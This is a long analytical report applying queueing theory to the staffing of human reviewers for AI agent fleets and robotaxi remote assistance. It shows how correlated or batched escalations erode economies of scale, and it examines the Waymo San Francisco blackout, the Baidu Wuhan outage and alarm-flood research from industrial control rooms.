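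The shock model suggests a possible source of this correlation. The common share is the chance that a shared shock caused a given agent's escalation, and such a shock hits any other agent with probability *q*. The correlation is therefore roughly the common share multiplied by *q*. With a common share of 5%, shocks that each hit 20% of the fleet produce a correlation of 0.01, whereas shocks that each hit 0.1% produce a correlation of 0.00005 and a standard deviation of 12, hardly more than independent agents would have.

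### Why a large fleet loses its advantage

Queueing researchers met this problem in call centres and hospitals. An unexpected event can raise everyone's need for help at once, on top of the usual daily pattern. Heemskerk, Mandjes and Mathijsen (2020), in *Staffing for Many-Server Systems Facing Non-Standard Arrival Processes*, attribute overdispersion to such a "random environment". A predictable daily peak does not cause it, because arrivals can still be Poisson around a rate that changes on schedule. Their staffing rule, which they fitted to data from an emergency department, keeps the form of the square-root rule but puts the actual variance *v* under the root in place of the mean:

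$$s = a + \beta\sqrt{v}.$$

Here *v* is the variance of the number of reviewers who would be busy if the company had an unlimited supply of them. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, work out the case in which chance multiplies the whole arrival rate by a factor *G* that averages 1. In terms of the offered load *a*, the variance is then

$$v = a + a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

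The term *a* is Poisson variation, which arises independently in each agent. The other term comes from the condition the agents share, and its square root grows in proportion to the load. The Poisson term dominates in a small fleet, so the square-root rule works well there. As the fleet grows, the shared term comes to dominate, and the number of spare reviewers has to grow as fast as the fleet.

In the example, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a Var(*G*) of about 1 if the shared condition lasts about an hour, much longer than a six-minute review. Even with such a small correlation between two agents, the rate for the whole fleet typically differs from its average by as much as the average itself. The table applies the rule with β = 1.9, as before, and the same correlation at every fleet size.

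| Agents | Reviewers if agents are independent | Per 10,000 agents | Reviewers if correlation is 0.01 | Per 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 119 | 12 | 290 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,060 | 11 | 2,890 | 29 |

Growing a fleet from 10,000 agents to a million reduces the number of reviewers needed per agent by a third if the agents fail independently, and by almost nothing if their failures are correlated. These counts are rough because the chance of waiting depends on the shape of the swings as well as their size.

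If arrivals were independent, adding spare staff in proportion to the load would provide more staff than needed. Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, simulated a queue with 50% more servers than the load required, and nobody waited in the simulated runs at loads of 50 and 100. By contrast, the correlated fleet in the table has nearly three times as many reviewers as its load requires, and some escalations would still have to wait.

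The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on whether the correlation stays the same as the fleet grows, which the company partly controls. If it adds 90,000 copies of the same agent in the same cloud region, the correlation probably won't fall. If it instead has 10,000 agents in each of ten cities, with a correlation of 0.01 within each city and none between them, good and bad hours in different cities partly cancel. A shared team of about 163 reviewers is then enough for all 100,000 agents, compared with 290 if the same correlation held across the whole fleet. Spreading agents across cities helps with power cuts and local weather, but not with a faulty update that reaches all ten.

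### Between the square root and a fixed proportion

Real arrivals may fall between full independence and a correlation that never weakens. Hong and colleagues studied calls to New York City's 311 line, which handles residents' non-emergency requests, on 96 weekdays from July to November 2017. They divided the day into 144 ten-minute periods and calculated the mean and variance of the number of calls in each. The variance grew as the mean to the power of about 1.21, whereas for Poisson arrivals it would equal the mean. This power law accounted for 97.74% of the differences in log variance between periods. Ecologists call such a pattern Taylor's law, after a 1961 study of animal populations.

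If the exponent is 1 + α, the staffing rule becomes

$$s = a + c\,a^{(1+\alpha)/2},$$

where *c* depends on how much waiting the company will accept and on how strongly, and for how long, the arrival rate strays from its average. An α of 0 gives the square-root rule, and an α of 1 makes the spare staff proportional to the load. With New York's 0.21, a tenfold increase in load multiplies the spare staff by 4.0, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule. That is a modest difference, but after a thousandfold increase the company would need about twice the spare staff that the square-root rule allows. In a numerical example with a load of 100 and an α of 0.5, Hong and colleagues arrive at 37 spare servers where the square-root rule gives 17.

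Hong and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which the arrival rate varies randomly but tends to return to its long-run average. Arrivals follow a Poisson process at the current rate. Neighbouring hours therefore resemble each other more than hours far apart, a pattern also found in call-centre records. Other researchers treat the true rate as fixed but unknown, in which case better forecasting would gradually remove the need for extra staff. In Hong and colleagues' model, the rate is random by nature, and no amount of past data removes that randomness.

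In the variance formula, Taylor's law corresponds to a correlation that weakens as the system grows, but too slowly to restore the full savings of a large pool. With an α of 0.21, tenfold growth cuts the correlation to about a sixth of its original value, but it would have to fall to a tenth for the square-root rule to hold.

New York's figure is a poor guide to what a fleet of agents would need. Agents that run on one model and receive the same updates at the same time have more in common than 311 callers, who share a city and its weather, so α could well be higher for agents. No one appears to have measured α for agents. The New York data also compare busy and quiet times at a single call centre, which is not quite the same as comparing large and small centres.

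A model in which the escalation rate fluctuates also describes sudden faults poorly. Suppose two fleets of 10,000 agents both average about 100 escalations an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. In the first, shared conditions continually raise and lower the rate, and a team of 30 reviewers can usually keep up. In the second, the agents behave independently for about 14 months, until one fault makes all 10,000 escalate at once. Sixteen reviewers are enough before the fault, and 30 are little better than 16 when it happens. A staffing rule based on a multiple of the standard deviation therefore can't give a sensible team size for both fleets.

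### Escalations that arrive in batches

A sudden fault is better modeled as many requests arriving at the same instant. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed such a model in *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* by extending their work on robotaxi assistance to any service where requests arrive in batches. They describe the queue with the mathematics of storage, originally used for dams. Each batch raises the level at once, and how it then drains depends on the number of reviewers.

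While there are more escalations than reviewers, every reviewer is busy and the backlog falls at a constant rate. Sixteen reviewers who take six minutes per escalation finish 160 an hour, whether 20 escalations are waiting or 2,000. Once there are fewer escalations than reviewers, some reviewers are idle, and the number of escalations in progress falls at a rate proportional to the number left. If nothing new arrived, it would halve about every four minutes. A large batch therefore spends nearly all its time in the first phase, when the number of reviewers determines how fast the backlog clears.

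The main result is that larger batches bring no economy of scale. If the batches double in size, the company has to double its staff to keep the same chance that all reviewers are busy. In an ordinary stream, the differences between individual arrivals partly cancel as volume grows, but this doesn't happen within a batch because its requests all arrive together. A manager who treats the batches as a faster stream of single requests will therefore hire too few people. Multiplying the team needed for single requests by the batch size gives too large a team, because members of a shared team can help with one another's work.

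When batches become both larger and more frequent, some economy of scale remains, and the spare staff grows as the load raised to a power between one half and one. Hong and colleagues' rule has the same form, but for a different reason. In a simulation with a load of about 100,000, arrivals in batches of 10 required nearly 700 more workers than the same number of single arrivals, which is less than 1% of the team but roughly triples the spare staff. When all the growth came from larger batches, the simulated team was nearly twice the size of the team for single arrivals and still performed worse.

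Escalations that arrive in a short enough burst have the same effect as a single batch of the same size. Daw and colleagues found this both for bursts set off by an outside event and for bursts in which each request can trigger more, as in contagion with *R* below 1. They argue that treating a burst as a batch is a natural approximation, because bursts may last seconds or minutes while a company sets its staffing for hours at a time.

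In their robotaxi example, though, each batch is one car's set of simulated scenarios. They warn that if the number of tasks per request grew with the fleet, remote assistance would become proportionally no cheaper than a safety driver in every car. It isn't obvious why a car would create more tasks when its owner buys more cars. The warning applies better to failures with a common cause, since a fault that hits 5% of the vehicles produces a batch that grows with the fleet. Even then, remote assistance could need far fewer than one person per car, but the number of staff per car would stop falling as the fleet grew.

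### 500 escalations at once

Return to the 10,000 agents and their 16 reviewers, and suppose that a faulty update makes 500 agents escalate in the same moment. On average, the reviewers already have 10 escalations in progress. Six of them are free and take one each, which leaves 494 in the queue. Assume that the reviewers work in order of arrival, that they keep to their usual speed, and that each escalation needs its own decision. (A company can sometimes answer many with one.) If *n* escalations are waiting, then approximately

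$$\text{wait of the last} = \frac{n}{s\mu}, \qquad \text{time to clear the backlog} = \frac{n}{s\mu-\lambda}.$$

The team finishes 160 escalations an hour, so the last of the 500 waits 494 / 160 hours, or about 3 hours 5 minutes. The backlog lasts much longer because the rest of the fleet keeps sending 100 ordinary escalations an hour, which join the back of the queue. That leaves spare capacity of only 60 an hour, so the backlog takes 494 / 60 hours to clear, or about 8 hours 14 minutes.

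During those eight hours, about 820 ordinary escalations arrive and have to wait too. Of the roughly 1,300 that wait, more than 60% are unrelated to the faulty update. The average wait among them is about an hour and a half, compared with 3.4 seconds across all escalations on a normal day.

To finish all 500 escalations within 15 minutes, the company would need about 210 reviewers. Each can complete two and a half reviews in that time, so the 500 require 200 people, and the ordinary load requires another 10. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the work divides evenly and no review runs long. If reviewers only had to start every escalation within 15 minutes, about 146 would be enough. On a normal day, a team of 210 would be busy less than 5% of the time, so a company would look for reserves it does not have to keep on duty.

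The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of shock.

| Agents that escalate at once | Last one waits (16 reviewers) | Backlog clears after (16 reviewers) | Reviewers needed to finish in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 min | 24 min | 22 |
| 100 | 35 min | 1 h 34 min | 50 |
| 500 | 3 h 5 min | 8 h 14 min | 210 |
| 1,000 | 6 h 13 min | 16 h 34 min | 410 |

Spare capacity determines how quickly a backlog clears, so adding even a few reviewers can shorten recovery more than proportionally. Doubling the reviewers from 16 to 32 cuts the wait for the last of the 500 by about half, to an hour and a half, and cuts the time to clear the backlog by about three quarters, to 2 hours 10 minutes.

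For the same reason, a large fleet that follows the square-root rule recovers more slowly than a small one. With 119 reviewers for 100,000 agents, a slightly smaller share of escalations has to wait on a normal day than with the team of 16. But if a fault makes 5% of the agents escalate at once, 5,000 requests arrive. The last one waits over 4 hours, and the backlog takes 26 hours to clear. The team finishes 1,190 escalations an hour but receives 1,000 ordinary ones, so it can reduce the backlog by only 190 an hour.

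Spreading the escalations over time also helps, though less than one might hope. If the 500 escalations arrive over one hour instead of all at once, the backlog still clears a little over eight hours after the start, and the last of them still waits about 2 hours 40 minutes. If they arrive over ten hours, the reviewers receive 150 requests an hour and can keep up, with an average wait of just over 4 minutes. A company may be able to spread requests out this way if they can safely wait at their source. In *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, the published version of their study, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) applied the theory to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City. They found that the tracing agency benefited significantly from employing more people than national guidance recommended, and that it might have done better still by changing the pattern in which cases reached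 it.

### One city against a national workforce

The number of remote operators needed can differ greatly depending on whether vehicles need help independently or all at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* cites an estimate of 19,072 operators for all driving in the United States. The estimate comes from an earlier paper by the same author, who applied Erlang C to vehicles that each need five minutes of help once every 397 hours. The 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at an average moment, out of about 12 million nationwide, would overwhelm those operators if they all needed help at once.

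The 19,072 operators work in shifts. If they worked 40-hour weeks and divided the hours evenly, about 4,500 would be on duty at any time, and each would receive 32 requests from Boston's vehicles instead of eight. The requests would also take longer than usual, because in the emergency that the paper describes, the vehicles cannot drive themselves and would each need a remote driver for more than five minutes.

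The estimate of the ordinary workload, however, is probably far too low. It uses the rate at which Waymo's cars disengaged in California in 2018, once every 397 hours. A disengagement occurs when automated driving stops and a person takes over, which is different from a request for remote assistance. The estimate implies one operator on duty for about 2,500 vehicles in motion, whereas Waymo had one assistant on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. At Waymo's ratio, the country would have about 270,000 operators on duty.

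The comparison with Boston depends heavily on a rate from 2018 and on whether every operator in the country could drop other work to help one city. A company that served only Boston at Waymo's ratio would have about 3,400 people on duty for its 147,000 cars. A fault in software that all vehicles shared would be worse, because 270,000 operators would face some 12 million requests.

### When the averages look adequate

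If such events are rare, the team can still appear to perform well over a long period. Suppose the shock of 500 happens once a month. The average arrival rate rises from 100 an hour to 100.7, and utilisation rises from 62.5% to 62.9%. Reviewers begin about 96% of the month's escalations within a minute. The average wait rises from 3.4 seconds to about 1 minute 44 seconds, which many companies would accept. A manager who saw only these figures in a monthly report would have no reason to hire anyone.

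This conclusion may be right if each minute an agent waits costs the same amount, even when hundreds wait together, because the average wait then accounts for the whole cost. A company whose agents sort old invoices, for example, could reasonably accept one day of long waits a month.

The argument fails when escalations have a deadline. *SARC* describes a limit of 600 seconds for a purchasing agent. If arrivals were independent, an escalation would wait longer than that for a reviewer two or three times a year. In the shock, reviewers start only about 33 of the 500 escalations in time. About 780 ordinary escalations also miss the limit while the backlog lasts, bringing the total to about 1,250 missed deadlines in one day. The average is also misleading when delays make one another worse, as when stopped cars block the road for other cars.

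Daw and colleagues show that a service with large batches can make people wait even when its utilisation is low, and they call the stress that batches cause "dangerous and deceptive". In the example, the reviewers are idle for more than a third of the month.

A better check is to count escalations in short periods and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. For Poisson arrivals the ratio is about 1. In a month with one shock of 500, the ratio for hourly counts is about 4.4, even though the average has hardly changed. In a month without a shock, it is about 1 again. If the faulty update comes once in three years, the company may have years of records in which escalations look independent. To plan for an event that rare, it would have to start from how many of its agents share a model, a cloud region or an update.

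## Two robotaxi fleets that stopped at once

Two robotaxi fleets have gone through something like the invented batch of 500 escalations. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a power cut caused so many Waymo cars to send requests for help that the people who answer them fell behind. In Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the road. Far more is known about the San Francisco incident, because a state regulator sent Waymo written questions and the city filed its own records in reply.

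### San Francisco from midday to midnight

Fortune reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went out. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi passenger services, that the first signals went dark at about noon and caused no notable trouble for the next few hours. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car may first request confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and it then waits for the answer.

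At about 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back to their depot because the power had failed at its own facilities too. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while waiting for answers, adding to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the remaining cars or bring them in. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

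Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The power cut may have grown during the afternoon, since firefighters did not go to the substation until 2:18 PM. The sun also set just before 5 PM, and a signal without power may be harder to recognise at a dark junction.

City records show that Waymo's cars were already causing problems in the early afternoon. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the substation, at 2:20 PM, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get in. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, later said problems with the fleet began "almost immediately". These reports could be true even if the total number of requests looked normal, because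 a few cars can block the wrong streets without raising the total much. A company that watched only its queue would not notice them.

The trouble continued after the suspension. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Delayed reporting may explain part of this, but a suspension only prevents new trips, and cars already out still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a safe place to park.

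Waymo may not have suspended service on its own initiative. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called one of the company's chief executives that Saturday to ask that the cars be removed immediately, and Lightsource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* suggests that Waymo may have been responding to him.

### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

The figures reported for that day measure different things. The number of signals crossed comes from Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and most of the others come from the two filings.

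| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 PM |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that Saturday |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 PM |
| Over 96% | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself |
| About 63 | Stops that ended with a person retrieving the car |
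| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city between 2 PM and midnight |

The 1,593 figure is the number of long stops, though people often mistake it for the number of vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. The average was 1.9 long stops per car, but some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Waymo has not published the number of different cars that stopped.

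The count uses the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that some resulted from other people's erratic driving, heavier traffic or ordinary situations such as a crowded merge. It also says that confirming that a car needed help would require an expert review of each stop.

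The caveat is fair, but slow answers from remote assistance may still have caused some of the other stops, including stops where the traffic lights worked. Waymo's examples include a car that yields behind a stationary vehicle, and that evening the stationary vehicle could have been another Waymo waiting for an answer.

Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been only one for every four or five signals crossed, so the cars handled most junctions without a long delay. The remaining stops can still cause a serious problem because they happen in the same district on the same evening. A count of stops over two minutes also doesn't show how serious each one was, since a car that blocked a lane for an hour counts the same as one that waited two and a half minutes.

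### The emergency hotline

The overload also reached a second queue, the telephone line that Waymo keeps for first responders. The city's 911 dispatchers call it when a Waymo car is in the way. Between roughly 3 and 8 PM they called 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold, according to the city. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes and the other 30 averaged about three and a half.

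SFMTA describes two emergencies in which these delays mattered. In the first, a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14 PM. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo field team would arrive, and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. In the second, firefighters went to a burning building near Grant Avenue at 5:32 PM. The city twice told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews. The dispatcher who called at 5:43 to have it removed was still on hold ten minutes later. Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in at least seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

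The dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Most of these calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. A power cut raises demand for every emergency service at once, so each minute a dispatcher spends on hold with Waymo does more harm than it would on a normal day.

At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed both remote assistance and the hotline, SFCTA reported. This suggests that some of the same people handled both queues. The Event Response Team, which deals with the police, also belongs to the same group as the other remote assistants. If routine requests from cars can delay a call from a fire crew, Waymo could protect the hotline by giving it separate staff or strict priority.

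However, the surge cannot be the whole explanation. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

When Waymo could not send someone in time, public employees moved the cars. Waymo knew of two such cases, but the city documented at least four and believes the true number is higher because its staff were too busy to write everything down. At the hearing, Carroll said that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*), and Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much.

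### Competing explanations

Waymo blames the size of the power cut and an outdated procedure. It introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked adequately in smaller outages. This explanation fits a correlated failure, since every car in the district faced the same dark traffic signals and the number of requests could grow with the fleet. Waymo nevertheless told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address.

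SFMTA is more concerned with what would happen with a much larger fleet or in a much larger emergency than with assigning blame, and it wants companies to prepare and test plans for both. It concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, and that the city does not design its records to do this.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, blamed Waymo's management. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He worried that thousands of robotaxis might block the roads after an earthquake, and argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises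 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle one.

Koopman said this within days of the power cut, and the figures Waymo released in January mostly support him. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of their long stops, so they were not broken. But the line between software and management is less clear than he implies, because software determines when a car requests confirmation, and Waymo's remedy was partly to change when it does so.

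His advice to suspend earlier is sound, but it doesn't specify when. A suspension at 5 PM, when requests surged, would have come 55 minutes sooner. One at 2:20 PM, when a car blocked the firefighters at the substation, would have come before any surge was visible. Neither would have cleared the streets immediately, because most trips in progress would still have had to finish and the depots also had power problems from about 3 PM.

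A different explanation circulated at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage had also disrupted cellular networks and discussed the risk that robotaxis could lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the number of requests. The large share of cars that drove on suggests that most could still reach an assistant or did not need one, but a weak connection might have slowed each answer. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that it is also unclear how a Waymo behaves while it waits.

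### Waymo's changes and two later tests

By the end of January 2026 Waymo had made two changes aimed at the surge. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more information about why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing Waymo added that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not give a date by which it could answer faster.

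Marking regions is probably the more valuable change, because it prevents many escalations rather than requiring people to answer them faster. The alert is useful only if Waymo acts on it, and on 20 December it might have sounded at about 5 PM, after a car had already delayed firefighters. Both changes also address only dark traffic signals, and the next two disruptions in San Francisco had other causes.

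On 4 July 2026, traffic from a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road, and crews had to tow them. A remote assistant can't do much for a car with an empty battery, so clearing the road depended on how many tow trucks there were and how easily they could get through the same traffic.

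On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo's response was much closer to what Koopman recommended, and the disruption seems to have been smaller. But a substation fire comes without a forecast, so the episode shows only that Waymo can reduce its exposure when it has warning.

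### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer later said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars stopped in traffic lanes, some on ring roads and elevated highways. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

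The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into fast traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one of them, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

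Other passengers also had trouble reaching help. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger whose calls from the car's emergency button kept getting cut off, and who dialled the official hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. But a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) waited ten minutes, pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds and left the car with a promise of a refund.

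Some of the staff who did answer did not know how widespread the problem was. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when a reporter called, a representative said they knew of no mass malfunction and offered to look into it only if given a vehicle number. Someone who treats each call as a separate case can't tell passengers whether to wait or get out, because that depends on how long the shared fault will last.

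### An unexplained cause and a national freeze

The police attributed the event to a "system failure" and left the details to an investigation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had probably lost communication with Baidu's central systems, since so many stopped together. He thought a fault in the driving software was less likely. A commentary published 100 days after the event, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as established and adds that it triggered a built-in rule to stop on the spot, but cites no official finding.

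No one appears to have published such a finding. The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. As of July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not explained the cause or its repairs.

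In April, China nonetheless stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety and improve monitoring. Apollo Go stopped taking orders in Wuhan, but services that already had permits continued elsewhere.

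The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. Apollo Go cars reappeared on Wuhan's streets in early July, some with safety drivers. In August people could order rides again in a few outer districts, away from the busiest roads, though some in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, it requires driverless vehicles to respond sensibly on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, this would do more to prevent a repeat than any increase in remote staff.

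### Whether more people would have helped

In San Francisco, working cars sent questions faster than people could answer them. Often a car needed only an answer, so more assistants would probably have shortened many of the stops. Extra assistants would have helped less with the cars that someone had to come and move.

The cars in Wuhan had apparently lost something they needed to drive. If they had lost their connection to Baidu's systems, remote operators could not have seen a car's surroundings or sent it instructions, so more operators could not have got the cars moving. More phone staff could still have told passengers what was happening and alerted the police sooner, and more field crews could have moved cars.

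Lu said that his car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, which complicates the lost-connection theory. Either the car still had some connection or it had regained one by then. If staff could move cars remotely all along, the shortage of people to answer emergency calls kept some passengers in the road longer than the fault required.

The main unknown for San Francisco is how many people could answer the requests, because Waymo has not said how many were on duty on the night of 20 December or how many of them were certified for this kind of request. Suppose all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, which is more than could have happened. If 70 people, Waymo's worldwide figure for the following February, took 30 seconds over each answer, the last car would have waited about 6 minutes. If only ten people could take these requests and each answer took two minutes,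 the last car would have waited 2 hours 46 minutes. The published figures are consistent with both cases. Waymo's problem would lie mostly outside the queue in the first case, for instance in retrieving cars, and would be a shortage of qualified staff in the second.

Waymo could settle the matter by releasing the number of requests in each hour, the distribution of waiting times and the staffing for that night, but it has released none of these. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. The company at first treated the number of stops as confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily while reserving the right to withhold such data in future. Reports to the commission give the duration and location of each stop, but the city is not allowed to see those reports.

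Baidu has not published how many of its cars were in service in Wuhan that evening, whether or when they lost contact, how many people were on duty, or how many calls went unanswered. Hundreds of its cars came off the city's streets afterwards, so the fault may have stopped only part of the fleet. If so, knowing why the rest kept running would help any company that wants to keep one fault from reaching all its vehicles.

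## How people perform when alarms and approvals flood in

Every waiting time calculated so far, including the estimates for San Francisco, assumes that reviewers work as quickly and accurately in a flood of requests as on a quiet day. Operators of refineries, pipelines and power stations have faced floods of alarms for decades, and researchers have timed their responses. Evidence about reviewers of AI agents is newer and comes mostly from software development, where people approve actions and code instead of answering alarms.

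### How one upset sets off many alarms

In a control room, an alarm sounds when an important measurement, such as a pressure or a liquid level, passes its limit. Pipes connect the equipment, so one fault can push many measurements past their limits. If a pump stops, the tank before it fills up, the vessel after it runs low, and a furnace further along may overheat because too little liquid reaches it. Protective systems then shut down some of the equipment, which disturbs whatever depended on it. Each change sets off its own alarms, so the operator gets many alarms for one problem.

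The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for instance more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so a brief lull does not split one flood into two. IChemE bases this definition on the American standard ISA-18.2 and on Publication 191 of EEMUA, a British-based association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024).

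Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits from EEMUA's 1999 guidance. In normal running, an operator should get fewer than one alarm every ten minutes. Two in ten minutes are manageable, and five are probably too many. In the first ten minutes after an upset, fewer than ten alarms are manageable and more than 20 are hard to cope with. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists a typical target of less than 1% of the time in alarm flood, or about seven hours a month.

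Alarm rates in real plants can be acceptable on average but very high at their peaks. A survey of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. A British government study found an average of five, and 95% of its consoles had monthly peaks of 31 to 50, at least three times the flood limit.

The limits did not come from experiments. David Strobhar, an engineer who specialises in operators' work, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA based its figures mainly on consensus and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them.

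### Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the accident in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Staff tried to keep the unit running, and liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into the blocked vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon, which exploded about five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant.

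In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to HSE's full 1997 investigation report. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood. The operators missed a simple problem, which was that liquid was entering a vessel and not coming out. HSE found that the number of alarms had made their response less effective and that the screens gave no overview of the process. Five hours might have been long enough to find one closed valve, but an operator who spends the whole time dealing with individual alarms has little time to work out why they keep coming.

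The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, also involved a flood of alarms and a misleading instrument. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the presidential commission that investigated it, and the control room had no means of suppressing the unimportant ones. A relief valve had also stuck open, but a light on the panel led the operators to think it had closed. Because both accidents combined these two problems, neither shows how much harm the alarms did by themselves.

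### Response times at higher alarm rates

Two experiments at Louisiana State University varied the alarm rate. In Uhack (2010), *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, 39 engineering and construction students volunteered to run a simulated pipeline carrying liquids. Each completed ten scenarios, five with a display that listed alarms by time and five with one that grouped them by priority. The scenarios had 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Response times were the same at every rate up to 10 and much longer at 20. The version published under the same title in 2015 recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The actual limit could be higher, because the experiment tested no rates between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes.

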